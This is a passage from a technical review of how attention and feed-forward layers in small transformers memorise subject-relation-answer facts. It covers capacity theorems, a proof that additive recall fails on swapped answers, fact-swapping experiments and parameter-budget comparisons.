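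The condition on $Hd_h$ comes from the number of lists. Cross-talk within a head's group is again worst when many of its tokens share an answer. Suppose that a head covers Japan and many countries that use the euro. For the query (Japan, currency), the euro already has one legitimate vote from "currency". Cross-talk from the euro countries adds about $\sqrt{|G|/d_h}$ to its score. If $|G|$ were as large as $d_h$, this could amount to a whole extra vote, and the euro might tie with the yen. A head can therefore handle somewhat fewer than $d_h$ tokens, and the heads together must cover all $S + R$ of them. (The formal version of the theorem mentions only $S$ in this condition, but that makes little difference unless there are more relations than subjects.)

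If $S \geq R \geq D$, multiplying the two conditions gives about $SR$ parameters, or one per fact up to constants and logarithms. The construction is less efficient when $D$ is much larger than $R$. With one relation and $S$ distinct answers, both $d$ and $Hd_h$ must be about $S$, so storing $S$ facts takes about $S^2$ parameters, while a single associative matrix could store them with about $S$. The extra parameters are needed because the list for "capital" has to fit every capital into one vector, even though the list doesn't help choose between them when there is only one relation.

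The theorem describes how the required size grows, but it would be a poor guide to the size of an actual model. Its formal version multiplies both conditions by the sixth power of a logarithm. For the dataset that Nichani and colleagues used, with 1,024 facts and a vocabulary of 385 tokens, that factor is more than four million.

### Where additive recall fails

Many relations share possible answers. For example, birthplaces and places of residence are both cities. Suppose Ann was born in Paris and lives in Rome, while Ben was born in Rome and lives in Paris. The lists for Ann, Ben, "born in" and "lives in" would all contain both cities, so every query would end in a tie.

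Giving some votes more weight than others does not help. Nichani and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption, so the proof that follows is not theirs, but it needs only four inequalities. Let $a$ be Ann's vote for Paris minus her vote for Rome, and let $b$ be the same difference for Ben. Let $p$ and $q$ be the corresponding differences for "born in" and "lives in". The four correct answers require:

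| Query | Right answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| (Ann, born in) | Paris | $a + p > 0$ |
| (Ann, lives in) | Rome | $a + q < 0$ |
| (Ben, born in) | Rome | $b + p < 0$ |
| (Ben, lives in) | Paris | $b + q > 0$ |

Adding the conditions for (Ann, born in) and (Ben, lives in) gives $a + b + p + q > 0$. Adding the conditions for (Ann, lives in) and (Ben, born in) gives $a + b + p + q < 0$. These inequalities cannot both be true, so no choice of votes gets all four queries right, although some get three right.

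The proof holds for any embeddings and any $d$. Larger vectors or trained embeddings would only change the values of $a$, $b$, $p$ and $q$, and no values work. For the same reason, a linear classifier cannot compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

### Heads that respond to the relation

The proof assumes that each token contributes the same amount to each answer's score in every query. Attention can avoid this, because how much a head attends to one token depends on what else is in the prompt. Two heads are enough to recall the facts about Ann and Ben. One attends to the subject only when the relation is "born in", and maps Ann to Paris and Ben to Rome. The other attends to the subject only when the relation is "lives in", and maps Ann to Rome and Ben to Paris.

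A head can switch on and off in this way even if the query always comes from the end token. For example, the "born in" head can give the token "lives in" a score of $2\beta$, the subjects a score of $\beta$, and "born in" a score of 0. When the prompt contains "lives in", that token gets almost all the attention, and the value-output matrix can map it to zero. When the prompt contains "born in", the subject has the highest score, so the head attends to it. The failure on Ann and Ben is therefore a limit of additive recall, which attention-only transformers can avoid.

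In the model of Nichani and colleagues without its feed-forward layer, a single head would not be enough. The softmax gives each token a weight that depends on its own attention score, then divides all the weights by their sum. This division scales the scores of all answers in a prompt equally, so it cannot change their ranking. Apart from the division, each answer's score is a sum of fixed votes, so the four inequalities apply again. With two heads, the divisors can differ, and the total is no longer a sum of fixed votes.

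Ravfogel and colleagues use one head per relation in the attention-only version of their Theorem 4.1, where all relations draw on the same pool of answers. Their prompts contain only a subject followed by a relation. Each subject's embedding has $R$ blocks, each encoding the answer for one relation. Ann's embedding would have one block for Paris as her birthplace and another for Rome as her home. The model needs $R$ heads of dimension $6 \log S$, which is the size of one block, and embeddings of length $6R \log S + 6 \log R + 1$. These heads don't store facts, since the answers are in the embeddings and the heads only extract the right block. In the two-head solution for Ann and Ben, however, the value-output matrices store the facts, and the embeddings can be random.

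### The rank of a set of facts

*Paying Attention to Facts* (Wong, 2025) proposes measuring a set of facts by its tensor rank, which, unlike the number of facts, reflects how much regularity they contain. The paper arranges the facts in a three-dimensional array, with axes for subjects, relations and answers. The array has a 1 for every fact and 0 everywhere else. A simple array is the product of three vectors, one along each axis, and the rank of an array is the smallest number of simple arrays that add up to it.

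The rank is at most the number of facts, and patterns in the facts can make it smaller. Wong proved that if you count the distinct answers for each relation and add up the counts, the rank cannot exceed the total. The same holds if you count by subject. For the 1,024 facts with $D = 8$, the sum over relations is at most 256.

One of his examples has three people and two relations that share their answers. Astrid was born in Singapore and lives in Malaysia, Bernard was born and lives in Singapore, and Colin was born and lives in Malaysia. The array for these six facts has rank 3. Wong wrote down a single head that answers all six queries by dividing its attention equally between the subject and the relation. Its value-output weights assign these votes, which the equal attention then halves:

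| Token | Malaysia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Astrid | 0 | 0 |
| Bernard | 0 | 4 |
| Colin | 4 | 0 |
| born in | 0 | 2 |
| lives in | 2 | 0 |

Astrid has no vote of her own, so the relation's votes determine her answers. Bernard's and Colin's votes outweigh the relation's. Additive recall can therefore work even when relations share answers, as long as no two people have swapped answers. If we add a fourth person who was born in Malaysia and lives in Singapore, that person's answers are Astrid's swapped, as with Ann and Ben, and no set of votes can answer every query correctly.

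A low tensor rank does not guarantee that additive recall will succeed. Additive recall fails on the four facts about Ann and Ben, even though their rank is 2, which is lower than the rank of Wong's six facts. Their birthplaces form the 2 by 2 identity table, and their homes form the same table with its columns swapped. Both tables are combinations of the same two rank-1 tables, which are the outer products of $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, each with itself.

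Wong also represents an attention layer as a three-dimensional array of the scores it gives each answer for each subject and relation. He lets the value-output dimension $d_{vo}$ differ from the query-key dimension $d_{qk}$ and estimates that the array's rank is at least $d + H d_{vo}$. This estimate is not a theorem, because it assumes that training keeps the contributions of different heads from overlapping much. It does not depend on $d_{qk}$, because even query-key weights of rank one can produce a high-rank attention pattern.

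A layer can memorise a set of facts with a much lower rank than it would need to reproduce the table of ones and zeros that marks the right answers, because each right answer only has to get the highest score. For example, the inner products of three unit vectors at 120 degrees to each other form a 3 by 3 table of rank 2. Replacing the largest entry in each row with 1 and the others with 0 gives the identity table, which has rank 3. Wong proved that the same operation can turn a table of rank 2 into one of any rank, by placing more points on the circle.

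His experiments found a large effect of this kind. He generated 548 random databases of at most 200 facts and 364 small attention layers, with up to four heads and embeddings of length 6 or less, and trained 3,947 random pairings of a layer and a database. When he counted an answer as correct if it ranked first, layers with an estimated rank of up to 10 could memorise databases with a rank bound of 80. When the answer also needed a probability of at least 0.75, layers could memorise databases whose rank was about three to four times their own. At a threshold of 0.95 the ratio fell to between one and two, and at 0.99 the layers failed even on databases of lower rank than their own, possibly because training stopped too early.

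At the 0.95 threshold, increasing $d_{vo}$ improved accuracy more than increasing $d_{qk}$. When their sum was fixed, which also fixes the number of attention parameters, accuracy rose as $d_{vo}$ took a larger share. This agrees with the hand-built solutions, in which the value-output weights hold the answers and the query-key weights only select tokens. The result is weaker evidence about where trained layers store the facts. Wong's value-output tables multiply the head's matrices by the embeddings, so they do not show how much of the information is in the matrices and how much is in the embeddings.

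### Bounds for other kinds of sequences

Nichani and colleagues also point to latent concept association, a recall task without subjects and relations, from *Do LLMs Dream of Elephants (When Told Not To)?* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024). The tokens in the prompt share hidden features with the answer, so the model has to combine information from several tokens. A one-layer transformer can use attention to gather this information and the value matrix as the associative memory that maps it to the answer.

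Other researchers have studied how many arbitrary sequences an attention layer can memorise. In their proofs, they first choose query-key weights that make the heads' outputs for different sequences linearly independent. A linear map can send independent vectors to any targets, so they can then find the remaining weights by solving a system of linear equations. The capacity depends on how many independent outputs the heads can produce.

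Mahdavi, Liao and Thrampoulidis (2023), in *Memorization Capacity of Multi-Head Attention in Transformers*, considered examples that consist of $n$ context vectors, one query vector and a label made of real numbers. They proved that $H$ heads can memorise at least

$$H\,\big(\min(n, d_h) - 1\big) + 1$$

examples, where $d_h$ is the query-key dimension. The result requires $n < d$, linearly independent vectors within each context, and query vectors of which any $n$ are linearly independent.

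The proof adds heads one at a time and uses each one to fit a new batch of examples. To protect the examples already memorised, it chooses query-key weights that saturate the new head's softmax on them, so the head always reads one fixed token there. These weights do not affect the new batch, and the head can be adjusted further to fit it. The $-1$ appears because the attention weights on $n$ tokens sum to one, so only $n - 1$ of them are free. If all examples share the same context and $d_h \geq n$, the number of independent outputs cannot exceed this. With a single context token, for instance, every head must copy that token, so all examples produce the same output.

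In experiments with random inputs, a shared context and 100 possible labels, accuracy increased almost linearly with the number of heads. Accuracy also rose with the context length and stopped improving once $d_h$ exceeded $n$, as the formula suggests.

Dana, Pydi and Chevaleyre (2025), in *Memorization in Attention-only Transformers*, proved a higher bound for sequences of tokens. For any context length, their one-layer model can memorise at least $Hd_h + d$ sequences, each with one correct next token. The extra $d$ comes from the bypass around attention, which acts like another head of dimension $d$. Like the construction of Nichani and colleagues, the proof works with query-key weights of rank one. It also relies on being free to choose the token and position embeddings, whereas Mahdavi and colleagues have to work with the inputs the dataset supplies.

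Dana and colleagues then trained attention-only models on all 2,500 ordered pairs of 50 tokens. With $d = d_h = 10$ and 20 heads, their bound guarantees 210 memorised pairs. Accuracy grew linearly with the number of heads, as in the formula, but considerably faster than the bound. With the number of heads fixed, accuracy grew with the square of $d_h$, which the formula does not predict. The bound therefore underestimates what training achieves.

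Wong's estimate has the same form as this bound, but it describes the rank of a layer's scores, whereas Dana and colleagues count memorised sequences. The other results also differ in what goes into the model and what it has to get right:

| Work | Input | Requirement | Embeddings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues | Subject and relation among noise, disjoint answer sets | Right answer ranks first | Random and fixed | All $SR$ facts if $d \gtrsim \max(R, D)$ and $Hd_h \gtrsim S + R$ |
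| Ravfogel and colleagues | Subject, then relation, shared answers | Right answer ranks first | Built to contain the answers | All $SR$ facts with $R$ heads of dimension $6 \log S$ |
| Wong | Subject, then relation | Right answer ranks first or passes a probability threshold | Part of the layer's weights | Estimated rank of at least $d + Hd_{vo}$ |
| Mahdavi and colleagues | $n$ context vectors and a query vector, with $n < d$ | Exact real-valued label | Supplied by the dataset | At least $H(\min(n, d_h) - 1) + 1$ examples |
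| Dana and colleagues | Arbitrary token sequences | Correct next token ranks first | Chosen in the proof | At least $Hd_h + d$ sequences |

These differences can greatly change how many facts a theorem guarantees. In the recall task of Nichani and colleagues, the end token gives every prompt the same query vector. This violates Mahdavi and colleagues' assumption that queries are independent, and their weaker bound for such cases guarantees only one memorised example, however many heads the layer has. Theorem 3 covers all $SR$ facts in the same task because it uses the disjoint answer sets and only requires the right answer to rank first.

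## How can a feed-forward layer hold the facts, and what must attention still do?

Additive recall fails when two people have the same two answers swapped between two relations, because each token adds the same amount to each answer's score in every query. A feed-forward layer can avoid this by responding to a combination of tokens. Nichani and colleagues use this in their Theorem 4, where attention picks out the subject and relation from the noise and copies both to the last position, and the feed-forward layer maps the combination to the answer.

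### How the layer looks up a pair

Each head finds the subject or relation from its group as in the attention-only construction, but its value-output weights now copy the token instead of turning it into a list of answers. One head can write in only $d_h$ independent directions, so each group gets $\lceil d/d_h \rceil$ heads, whose value-output matrices add up to the identity. For the query (France, capital), attention then outputs

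$$A(X) = \varphi(\text{France}) + \varphi(\text{capital})$$

These attention weights depend on which tokens are subjects and relations, but not on any answer. If France moved its capital, only the feed-forward layer would have to change.

The feed-forward layer has to be nonlinear to treat "France" differently depending on the relation. A linear layer $L$ would turn the sum into $L\varphi(\text{France}) + L\varphi(\text{capital})$, which is additive recall again and fails on the same facts.

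The full proof keeps the subject and the relation apart. It uses only the part of the subject's embedding that lies in one half of the space, $x_s$, and the part of the relation's embedding that lies in the perpendicular half, $x_r$. The layer's input is $x_s + x_r$. The rest follows the standalone construction. With enough hidden units, the output is close to

$$\sum_{s', r'} \langle x_s, x_{s'} \rangle^p \, \langle x_r, x_{r'} \rangle^k \, \varphi(a(s', r'))$$

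up to a constant factor, where $a(s', r')$ is the answer to the stored query $(s', r')$ and $p$ and $k$ are odd whole numbers.

The product acts like a logical "and", because it is large only if both the subject and the relation match. With $d = 64$ and $p = k = 3$, a stored fact with the right subject but the wrong relation typically gets about 0.6% of the weight of the right fact, and a fact that matches neither gets about 0.003%. A plain power of the overlap between whole inputs would be less selective. The inputs for (France, capital) and (France, currency) share the half that encodes France, so their overlap is about $1/2$ however large $d$ is, and even the sixth power would give the wrong fact about 1.6% of the right fact's weight.

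This lookup works even when different relations share answers, so it can store the facts about Ann and Ben, where Paris and Rome are answers to both relations.

The bypass around the feed-forward layer adds the attention output to the final vector, which gives the tokens "France" and "capital" scores that compete with the answer's. Making the layer's output weights larger solves this by raising the answer's score without affecting the bypass.

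### What each size condition is for

Up to logarithmic factors, the theorem requires

$$md \gtrsim SR, \qquad m \gtrsim \max_a C(a), \qquad H d_h \gtrsim S + R$$

where $C(a)$ is the number of facts whose answer is $a$.

The two conditions on $m$ come from using a finite number of hidden units to approximate an average. This gives each stored fact's weight a random error with variance about $1/m$, which shifts the output slightly along that fact's answer vector. When we score a different answer, the two answer vectors are nearly perpendicular, which reduces the variance by a factor of $d$, so all $SR$ facts together contribute about $SR/(md)$. The $C(a)$ facts whose answer is the one we are scoring get no such reduction, and they contribute about $C(a)/m$. Both totals must be small compared with the signal.

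Suppose there are 10,000 people, 10 relations and $d = 100$. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the 100,000 facts require $m$ to be at least 1,000. If half the people have the same citizenship, the condition on shared answers raises this minimum to 5,000. An average answer belongs to only about $S/D$ facts, so this condition often has no effect. The standalone Theorem 2 has no such condition, even when many inputs share an answer, because it uses different weights. The condition may therefore come from this construction rather than from the task.

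The condition on $H d_h$ comes from the need to find the tokens. A head's query-key weights can hold somewhat fewer than $d$ tokens in superposition, so the construction has about $(S+R)/d$ groups of tokens. With $d/d_h$ heads for each group, $H$ is about $(S+R)/d_h$. Attention therefore needs on the order of $d(S+R)$ parameters, even though it stores no answers. This number depends on how many tokens the heads must recognise, so it stays the same if only some of the $SR$ pairs have answers. The feed-forward layer can be smaller in that case, because $md$ only has to exceed the number of facts stored.

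The embedding length $d$ no longer has to exceed $R$ and $D$, because attention never writes a whole list of answers into one vector. The formal version requires $d$ to be at least a small fixed power of $S$ and of $R$. Like Theorem 2, it assumes a polynomial activation.

### Why a layer that works alone can fail inside a transformer

The proof makes the attention scores arbitrarily large, so each head reads exactly one token. A trained head has finite scores, so some of its attention falls on other tokens. Suppose 90% falls on the right token and 10% on a single junk token whose vector is perpendicular to the right token's vector. After normalisation to length 1, the attention output is about 0.11 away from the key, the vector that the feed-forward layer has stored.

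Whether the layer still gives the right answer depends on its decoding margin. Let $\gamma$ be the margin of a fact at its exact key $k$, and let $L$ be the fastest rate at which any difference between two answers' scores can change as the input moves. If the layer receives $q$ instead of $k$, the margin is at least

$$\gamma - L\,\|q - k\|$$

With $L = 5$ and a distance of 0.11, a margin above 0.55 guarantees the right answer. A fact with a margin of 0.01 counts as stored, but a small error in the key can change the answer. $\gamma$ means little without $L$, because doubling the output weights doubles both. The guarantee assumes the error is in the worst possible direction, so a fact with a smaller margin may still be recalled correctly.

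Researchers have studied this problem with the junk-token task of Dugan and colleagues, called Synthetic Sequential Factual Recall. Its single key token represents a whole query such as "capital of France", and the value paired with it is the answer, so nothing has to combine a subject with a relation. In the version of Garcia and colleagues, a fixed query token ends the prompt:

> j4, j1, j7, key 212, j2, j2, j9, query → value 1840

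Garcia and colleagues used the task to compare storage with recall. They trained an attention layer on a practice version in which every key was its own answer, then froze it. Next, they trained separate feed-forward layers to store 2,048 random facts with $d = 128$, using 16 hidden widths from 16 to 256 and four random seeds per width. They put each feed-forward layer into the transformer and tested it without further training.

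As the width grew, the feed-forward layers answered every exact key correctly before the transformers answered every prompt correctly. A layer stored all the facts once its smallest margin was positive, but the transformer's accuracy lagged until that margin was clearly above zero. Margins varied from fact to fact, and the share of facts with large enough margins closely tracked the transformer's accuracy.

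Two further measurements support this explanation. When Garcia and colleagues lengthened the junk from 2 to 16 tokens and enlarged the junk vocabulary to match, the distance between the attention output and the stored key grew. When they moved the keys of a hand-built layer by a controlled distance, the layer's smallest margin fell in proportion to that distance.

They also proved that the number of feed-forward parameters can still grow only as $N \log N$ inside a transformer, as in a standalone layer. The proof requires every margin to exceed a fixed constant and the error in the key to stay below a ceiling. This ceiling is lower when the layer is more sensitive to its input or when more facts share the same $d$. The theorem therefore assumes accurate attention and does not show that training will produce it.

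### Checking that the transformer uses the layer

High accuracy on this task could also come from attention weights that have memorised the facts. Dugan and colleagues designed their swap test to rule this out. Fact-adaptive accuracy is their term for the transformer's accuracy on the new facts after the swap, without further training. The attention weights were not trained on the new facts, so memorising the old ones doesn't help.

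Four changes to a one-layer transformer were enough for fact-adaptive accuracy above 99%. Garcia and colleagues later named only two changes they had to make to a standard design: removing the bypass around attention and fixing the value and output matrices. However, their basic set-up already included close equivalents of the other two.

| Change by Dugan and colleagues | Effect | Set-up of Garcia and colleagues |
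|---|---|---|
| Use the same embeddings in the transformer and the inserted layer | The stored keys and values match the transformer's tokens | Same embeddings, frozen |
| Remove the bypasses | The last token's own vector does not mix with the key | No bypass around attention |
| Freeze the normalisation before the layer | Inputs have the same length as the stored keys | Normalisation to length 1 |
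| Fix the value and output matrices to the identity | Attention copies tokens and cannot turn them into answers | Same |

Dugan and colleagues searched for the smallest layer that passed the 99% test for sets of 256 to 16,384 facts, taking the best of four runs at each size. The required size grew at close to the theoretical rate, both for layers trained by gradient descent and for their own hand-built layers. NTK layers became far too large as the number of facts grew. Using a gated layer instead of an ordinary ReLU layer made almost no difference to the required size.

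Garcia and colleagues required 100% fact-adaptive accuracy on sets of 64 to 8,192 facts, with one run per setting. Their best hand-built layers needed at most three times as many parameters as trained ones. For standalone layers, the gap was about six- to tenfold. NTK layers needed 15 to 63 times more parameters than the best hand-built layers.

Garcia and colleagues also repeated the experiment with a different criterion, 99% accuracy on the training facts. By this measure, transformers with trained layers or with their constructions stored roughly two to eight times as many facts with the same number of parameters. They suggest that attention was helping to store the facts. This is plausible, but part of the difference could come from the lower threshold, since the last 1% of facts may each take more parameters to store than the rest.

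To test more realistic vectors, they recorded the inputs and outputs of a middle feed-forward layer in Qwen3-0.6B, a small pretrained language model, and used them as keys and values in a one-layer transformer. The required size again grew roughly as $N \log N$. But in this experiment they kept the bypass around attention, let the value and output matrices train, and measured accuracy only on the training facts. The result shows that such a transformer can recall facts with these vectors, but not that the feed-forward layer alone supplied them.

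### More facts stored, fewer retrieved

Increasing a layer's capacity can make the layer harder for a transformer to use. Dugan and colleagues define usability as fact-adaptive accuracy divided by the fraction of facts the layer stores. If a layer stores 90% of the facts and the transformer gets 72% right, usability is 80%.

They varied how strongly they evened out stretched embeddings before training the layer, a step that increases capacity. With stronger treatment, layers stored more facts, but transformers retrieved a smaller share of them. Usability also fell as the layer's Lipschitz constant rose. This constant, like $L$ above, is the greatest rate at which the output can change with the input. The experimenters estimated it for the answer scores at 100 randomly chosen keys. Inside transformers, they used a gated version of the NTK construction because the ordinary two-layer form had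 too large a Lipschitz constant.

Dugan and colleagues suspect that sensitive layers make the surrounding transformer harder to train. However, in their experiment with different hidden widths, Garcia and colleagues had already frozen the attention layer when they inserted the feed-forward layer. The lag there can therefore be explained by noisy keys, but not by difficulty training through the layer. Both problems may contribute when attention trains around an inserted layer.

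How a layer learns its facts can also matter. For a task with sentences about books, Garcia and colleagues trained two layers of the same size. One was trained with cross-entropy, which rewards a high probability for the right answer, and the other with squared error, which rewards an output close to the answer's whole vector. The cross-entropy layer recalled every fact on its own, but the transformer that contained it reached only about 90%. With the squared-error layer, the transformer reached 99.8%.

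### Replacing facts in sentences

The book task tests whether swapping works when a model must also predict ordinary words. The facts are pairs of book titles and authors from the website Goodreads, and they appear in sentences such as "The author of 1984 is George Orwell". Each title and author's name is a single token.

The transformer for this task has one layer, in which a trained router sets how much to use the frozen fact-storing layer and how much to use a small linear component that can learn the wording of the sentences. There are no bypasses, and the value and output matrices are again fixed to the identity. When Dugan and colleagues replaced the fact-storing layer with one that held an entirely different assignment of authors to books, the model gave the new authors with over 99% accuracy, and its loss on the other words rose by about 3%.

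Garcia and colleagues then changed only some of 16,384 facts, each appearing in 16 wordings. They compared swapping with three existing methods, ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which make targeted changes to a layer's weights instead of replacing the layer. The table shows results after editing 1,638 facts, or 10% of the total. The last column is the model's perplexity on the other words after the edit divided by its perplexity before, so 1.00 means no change and higher values mean worse predictions.

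| Method | Edited facts correct | Edited facts correct in other wordings | Unedited facts correct | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping the layer | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 1.02 |
| AlphaEdit | 48.2% | 48.2% | 76.6% | 1.01 |
| MEMIT | 0.4% | 0.3% | 99.5% | 1.00 |
| ROME | 83.4% | 83.2% | 0.1% | 2.41 |

Swapping also worked with a hand-built layer, but it required a hidden width of 1,024 instead of 512. The overall score, which combines the three accuracies, stayed above 0.98 for edits of up to 10% of the facts.

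These results show more strongly that the layer is a replaceable store than that swapping it is a practical way to edit language models. The replacement layer is built from a complete list of the facts, including those that should stay the same, and an editor of a pretrained model has no such list. The experimenters also had to adapt the three other methods, which were designed for large models, to a single layer.

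In both the junk-token task and the book task, one token identifies the fact, so neither tests the lookup in Theorem 4. If each fact were identified by a separate subject and relation, attention would have to deliver both tokens in the right proportions. The stored keys would also be closer together, leaving less room for error in what attention delivers. Two unrelated keys of length 1 are typically about 1.41 apart, but (France, capital) and (France, currency) would be only about 1 apart.

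## How far can attention and feed-forward parameters replace each other?

In the one-layer model, attention has $4Hdd_h$ parameters and the feed-forward layer has $2md$. Nichani and colleagues conclude that a transformer can replace one kind of parameter with the other, because perfect recall is possible if either count grows in proportion to the number of facts, up to logarithmic factors. But storing facts in attention alone takes many parameters when relations have many possible answers, and a model that stores its facts in the feed-forward layer still needs attention to find the subject and the relation.

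### A budget for 10,000 facts

Suppose there are 1,000 people and 10 relations, each with 200 possible answers, so $S = 1{,}000$, $R = 10$ and $D = 200$. The figures below ignore constants and logarithms, so they show how the requirements compare but not how large a real model would be.

If attention stores the facts, the embeddings must be long enough to hold a list of 200 answers, so $d = 200$. The heads must cover all 1,010 subjects and relations, so $Hd_h = 1{,}010$. The product $Hdd_h$ is then 202,000, or about 20 per fact. Attention has four times that many parameters, or 808,000.

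If the feed-forward layer stores the facts, $md$ only has to be 10,000, or 20,000 parameters. The embeddings can also be shorter, and with $d = 50$ the layer needs a width of $m = 200$. Attention must still pick 1,010 tokens out of the noise, which takes $Hdd_h = 50{,}500$, or 202,000 parameters. The whole model has 222,000 parameters, about a quarter as many as the attention-only model. Attention accounts for 91% of them, even though it stores no answers.

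The saving comes from the shorter embeddings. With $d = 200$, finding the tokens alone would take 808,000 attention parameters, as many as the attention-only model uses to both find the tokens and store the facts.

The number of answers per relation has a large effect on the attention-only model and none on the feed-forward requirement:

| Answers per relation ($D$) | Attention-only storage ($Hdd_h$) | Feed-forward storage ($md$), without the attention filter |
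|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,100 | 10,000 |
| 50 | 50,500 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 202,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,010,000 | 10,000 |

In these constructions, attention and feed-forward parameters can replace each other nearly one-for-one only when $D$ is no larger than about $R$. With 1,000 subjects and 100 relations that have 100 answers each, for example, attention-only storage needs $Hdd_h = 110{,}000$ for 100,000 facts. When $D$ is larger than $R$ and there are many more subjects than relations, attention needs about $D/R$ times as much.

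This penalty comes from additive recall and may not apply to every attention-only model. Heads that respond to the relation, like the two that recall the facts about Ann and Ben, write a single answer instead of a list, so they might avoid it. Nichani and colleagues do not prove that attention-only storage always incurs this penalty.

Feed-forward layers cannot find the tokens, so attention always needs a minimum number of parameters. The estimate of $4d(S+R)$ is probably too high, because the construction uses query-key weights of rank one. A model whose query-key dimension could be set separately would need only about half as many parameters.

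### The fewest bits that could hold the facts

Theorem 8 of Nichani and colleagues gives a lower bound for the whole recall task. It assumes that the answer sets and the answers are random. If a model with $B$ bits recalls every fact with zero loss, then

$$B \geq SR \log_2 D + (1 - c)\,RD \log_2 \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{D}$$

where $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and $c$ is a constant between 0 and 1. The first term is the information needed to pick one of $D$ answers for each of the $SR$ facts. The second is the information about which tokens belong to each relation's answer set.

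For the 10,000 facts above, the first term is about 76,000 bits. This example has fewer subjects than the theorem requires, but the first term still follows from counting the possible assignments once the answer sets are known. Raising $D$ from 10 to 1,000 triples the first term, from about 33,000 to 100,000 bits, but multiplies the attention-only requirement by 100. Additive storage is therefore far from the limit when relations have many answers.

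The constants missing from this calculation matter. A feed-forward layer with 20,000 parameters would have to store 3.8 bits per parameter, about five times as much as the best single matrix stores, so a real layer would have to be larger. If the layer were 30 times larger, the feed-forward model would have 802,000 parameters and its advantage would nearly disappear, although the attention-only figure also leaves out constants.

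The theorem treats the model's weights as a single pool of bits, so it allows any division of those bits between attention and the feed-forward layer. Because it also assumes that the learner already knows which tokens are subjects and relations, it can't show how many parameters attention needs to find them.

### Training models of different shapes

Nichani and colleagues tested the trade-off by training one-layer transformers with different proportions of attention and feed-forward parameters. They set $Hd_h = \alpha d$ and $m = \beta d$, so each model had $(4\alpha + 2\beta)d^2$ parameters (a standard transformer has $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 4$). They tried more than 20 combinations, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ each between 1/4 and 4. Attention's share of the parameters ranged from 11% ($\alpha = 1/4$, $\beta = 4$) to 94% ($\alpha = 4$, $\beta = 1/2$).

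For each model size, they used binary search to find the largest set of facts that the model could learn to 99% accuracy. They fixed $D = 8$ and $S = R$, trained every model for 16,384 steps, and kept the best result from three learning rates.

The number of facts stored grew in proportion to the total number of parameters across this range of shapes. The general trend was the same with 4 heads or 16, with $D = S$, and with many more subjects than relations ($S = R^2$). The experiments also varied the attention and feed-forward parameter counts separately on the dataset of 1,024 facts with $S = R = 32$. A model with fewer feed-forward parameters could still reach nearly perfect accuracy if it had more attention parameters, and vice versa. But accuracy fell when attention was too small, as the condition $Hd_h \gtrsim S + R$ predicts.

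Total size was therefore the main limit on capacity in these experiments. But in most of the datasets, the number of answers per relation ($D$) was no larger than the number of relations ($R$), and the theory predicts that attention and feed-forward parameters can replace each other at an equal rate in that case. In the main experiment $D$ was 8, and $R$ exceeded 8 in any dataset with more than 64 facts. When $S = R$, setting $D = S$ makes $D$ equal to $R$, so $D$ still isn't larger. A stronger test would use few relations with many answers each, as in the budget above, where the additive construction needs about 20 times as many attention parameters.

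The results also do not show where any particular model stored its facts. Extra attention parameters might store answers, or they might deliver the subject and relation more accurately, so that the feed-forward layer can use facts it already stores. The models with the most extreme shapes give some indirect evidence that attention stored facts. If the feed-forward layer stored every fact in all of them, it would have to store about 15 times as many facts per parameter in the attention-heavy models as in the feed-forward-heavy ones. Nichani and colleagues accordingly suggest that a model can store facts in both places at once.

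### Language models without feed-forward layers

Researchers can also test this question in deeper models trained on sentences. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people and trained language models on them from scratch. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer. Together with gender, these amount to 47.6 bits per person, and the names add more. Because the details were random, the models could only memorise them.

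Allen-Zhu and Li used the probabilities each model gave to the correct names and details to calculate how many bits it had learned. The result is all 47.6 bits if the model gives every correct detail a probability of 1, and zero if it gives every option the same probability. The capacity ratio is the total number of bits learned divided by the number of parameters, in bits per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li's main models used the GPT-2 architecture with a newer method of encoding positions, and had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. The number of bits stored per parameter depended on how often the models encountered each fact. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, usually in varied wording, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 exposures, the best models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

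They then shrank the feed-forward layers or removed them altogether:

| Feed-forward layers | After 1,000 exposures | After 100 exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Full size | About 2 bits per parameter | About 1 bit per parameter |
| A quarter of full size | About the same | About the same |
| None | About the same | Lower by a factor of more than 1.5 |

With enough training, the attention-only models stored as much per parameter as standard ones, but less per layer. Attention accounts for a third of a standard layer's parameters, so a model without feed-forward layers needs three times as many layers to match a standard model's size at the same width.

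The difference at 100 exposures suggests that feed-forward layers help a model learn facts faster, even if they do not raise the number it can eventually store. Two levels of exposure are too few to show how the gap closes. The type of feed-forward layer had a similar effect. GPT-2 stored up to 1.3 times as much as models with the LLaMA and Mistral architectures after 100 exposures, but about the same amount after 1,000. Allen-Zhu and Li traced the difference to gated feed-forward layers, which are harder to train. This fits with Dugan and colleagues' finding that gated and ordinary layers needed to be almost the same size to store a set of facts.

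Allen-Zhu and Li reasonably concluded that attention layers can store knowledge, but their attention-only models had trainable embeddings, which could have held some of that knowledge. The models also had several layers, so they could combine tokens in ways that a one-layer model cannot.

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate of overall capacity, 2 bits per parameter, with a 2025 estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. The two estimates use different measures of memorisation, so the higher one is not evidence that feed-forward layers matter more or less than Allen-Zhu and Li found.

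### Removing feed-forward layers under tighter controls

Deleting feed-forward layers changes a model's parameter count and computation, and replacing them with more attention layers also changes its depth. Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues (2026) separated these effects in *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* by comparing an attention-only model, with 20 layers and 24 million parameters, with three standard models. They tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture and trained the models on 105 billion tokens of synthetic text rich in reasoning.

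They measured loss in nats, so a loss 0.01 higher means the model gives the correct next token about 1% less probability on average.

| Quantity kept equal | Size of the standard model | Lead of the standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 4 layers, 24 million parameters | 0.0055 nats |
| Training computation | 9 layers, 43 million parameters | 0.263 nats |
| Number of layers | 20 layers, 87 million parameters | 0.470 nats |

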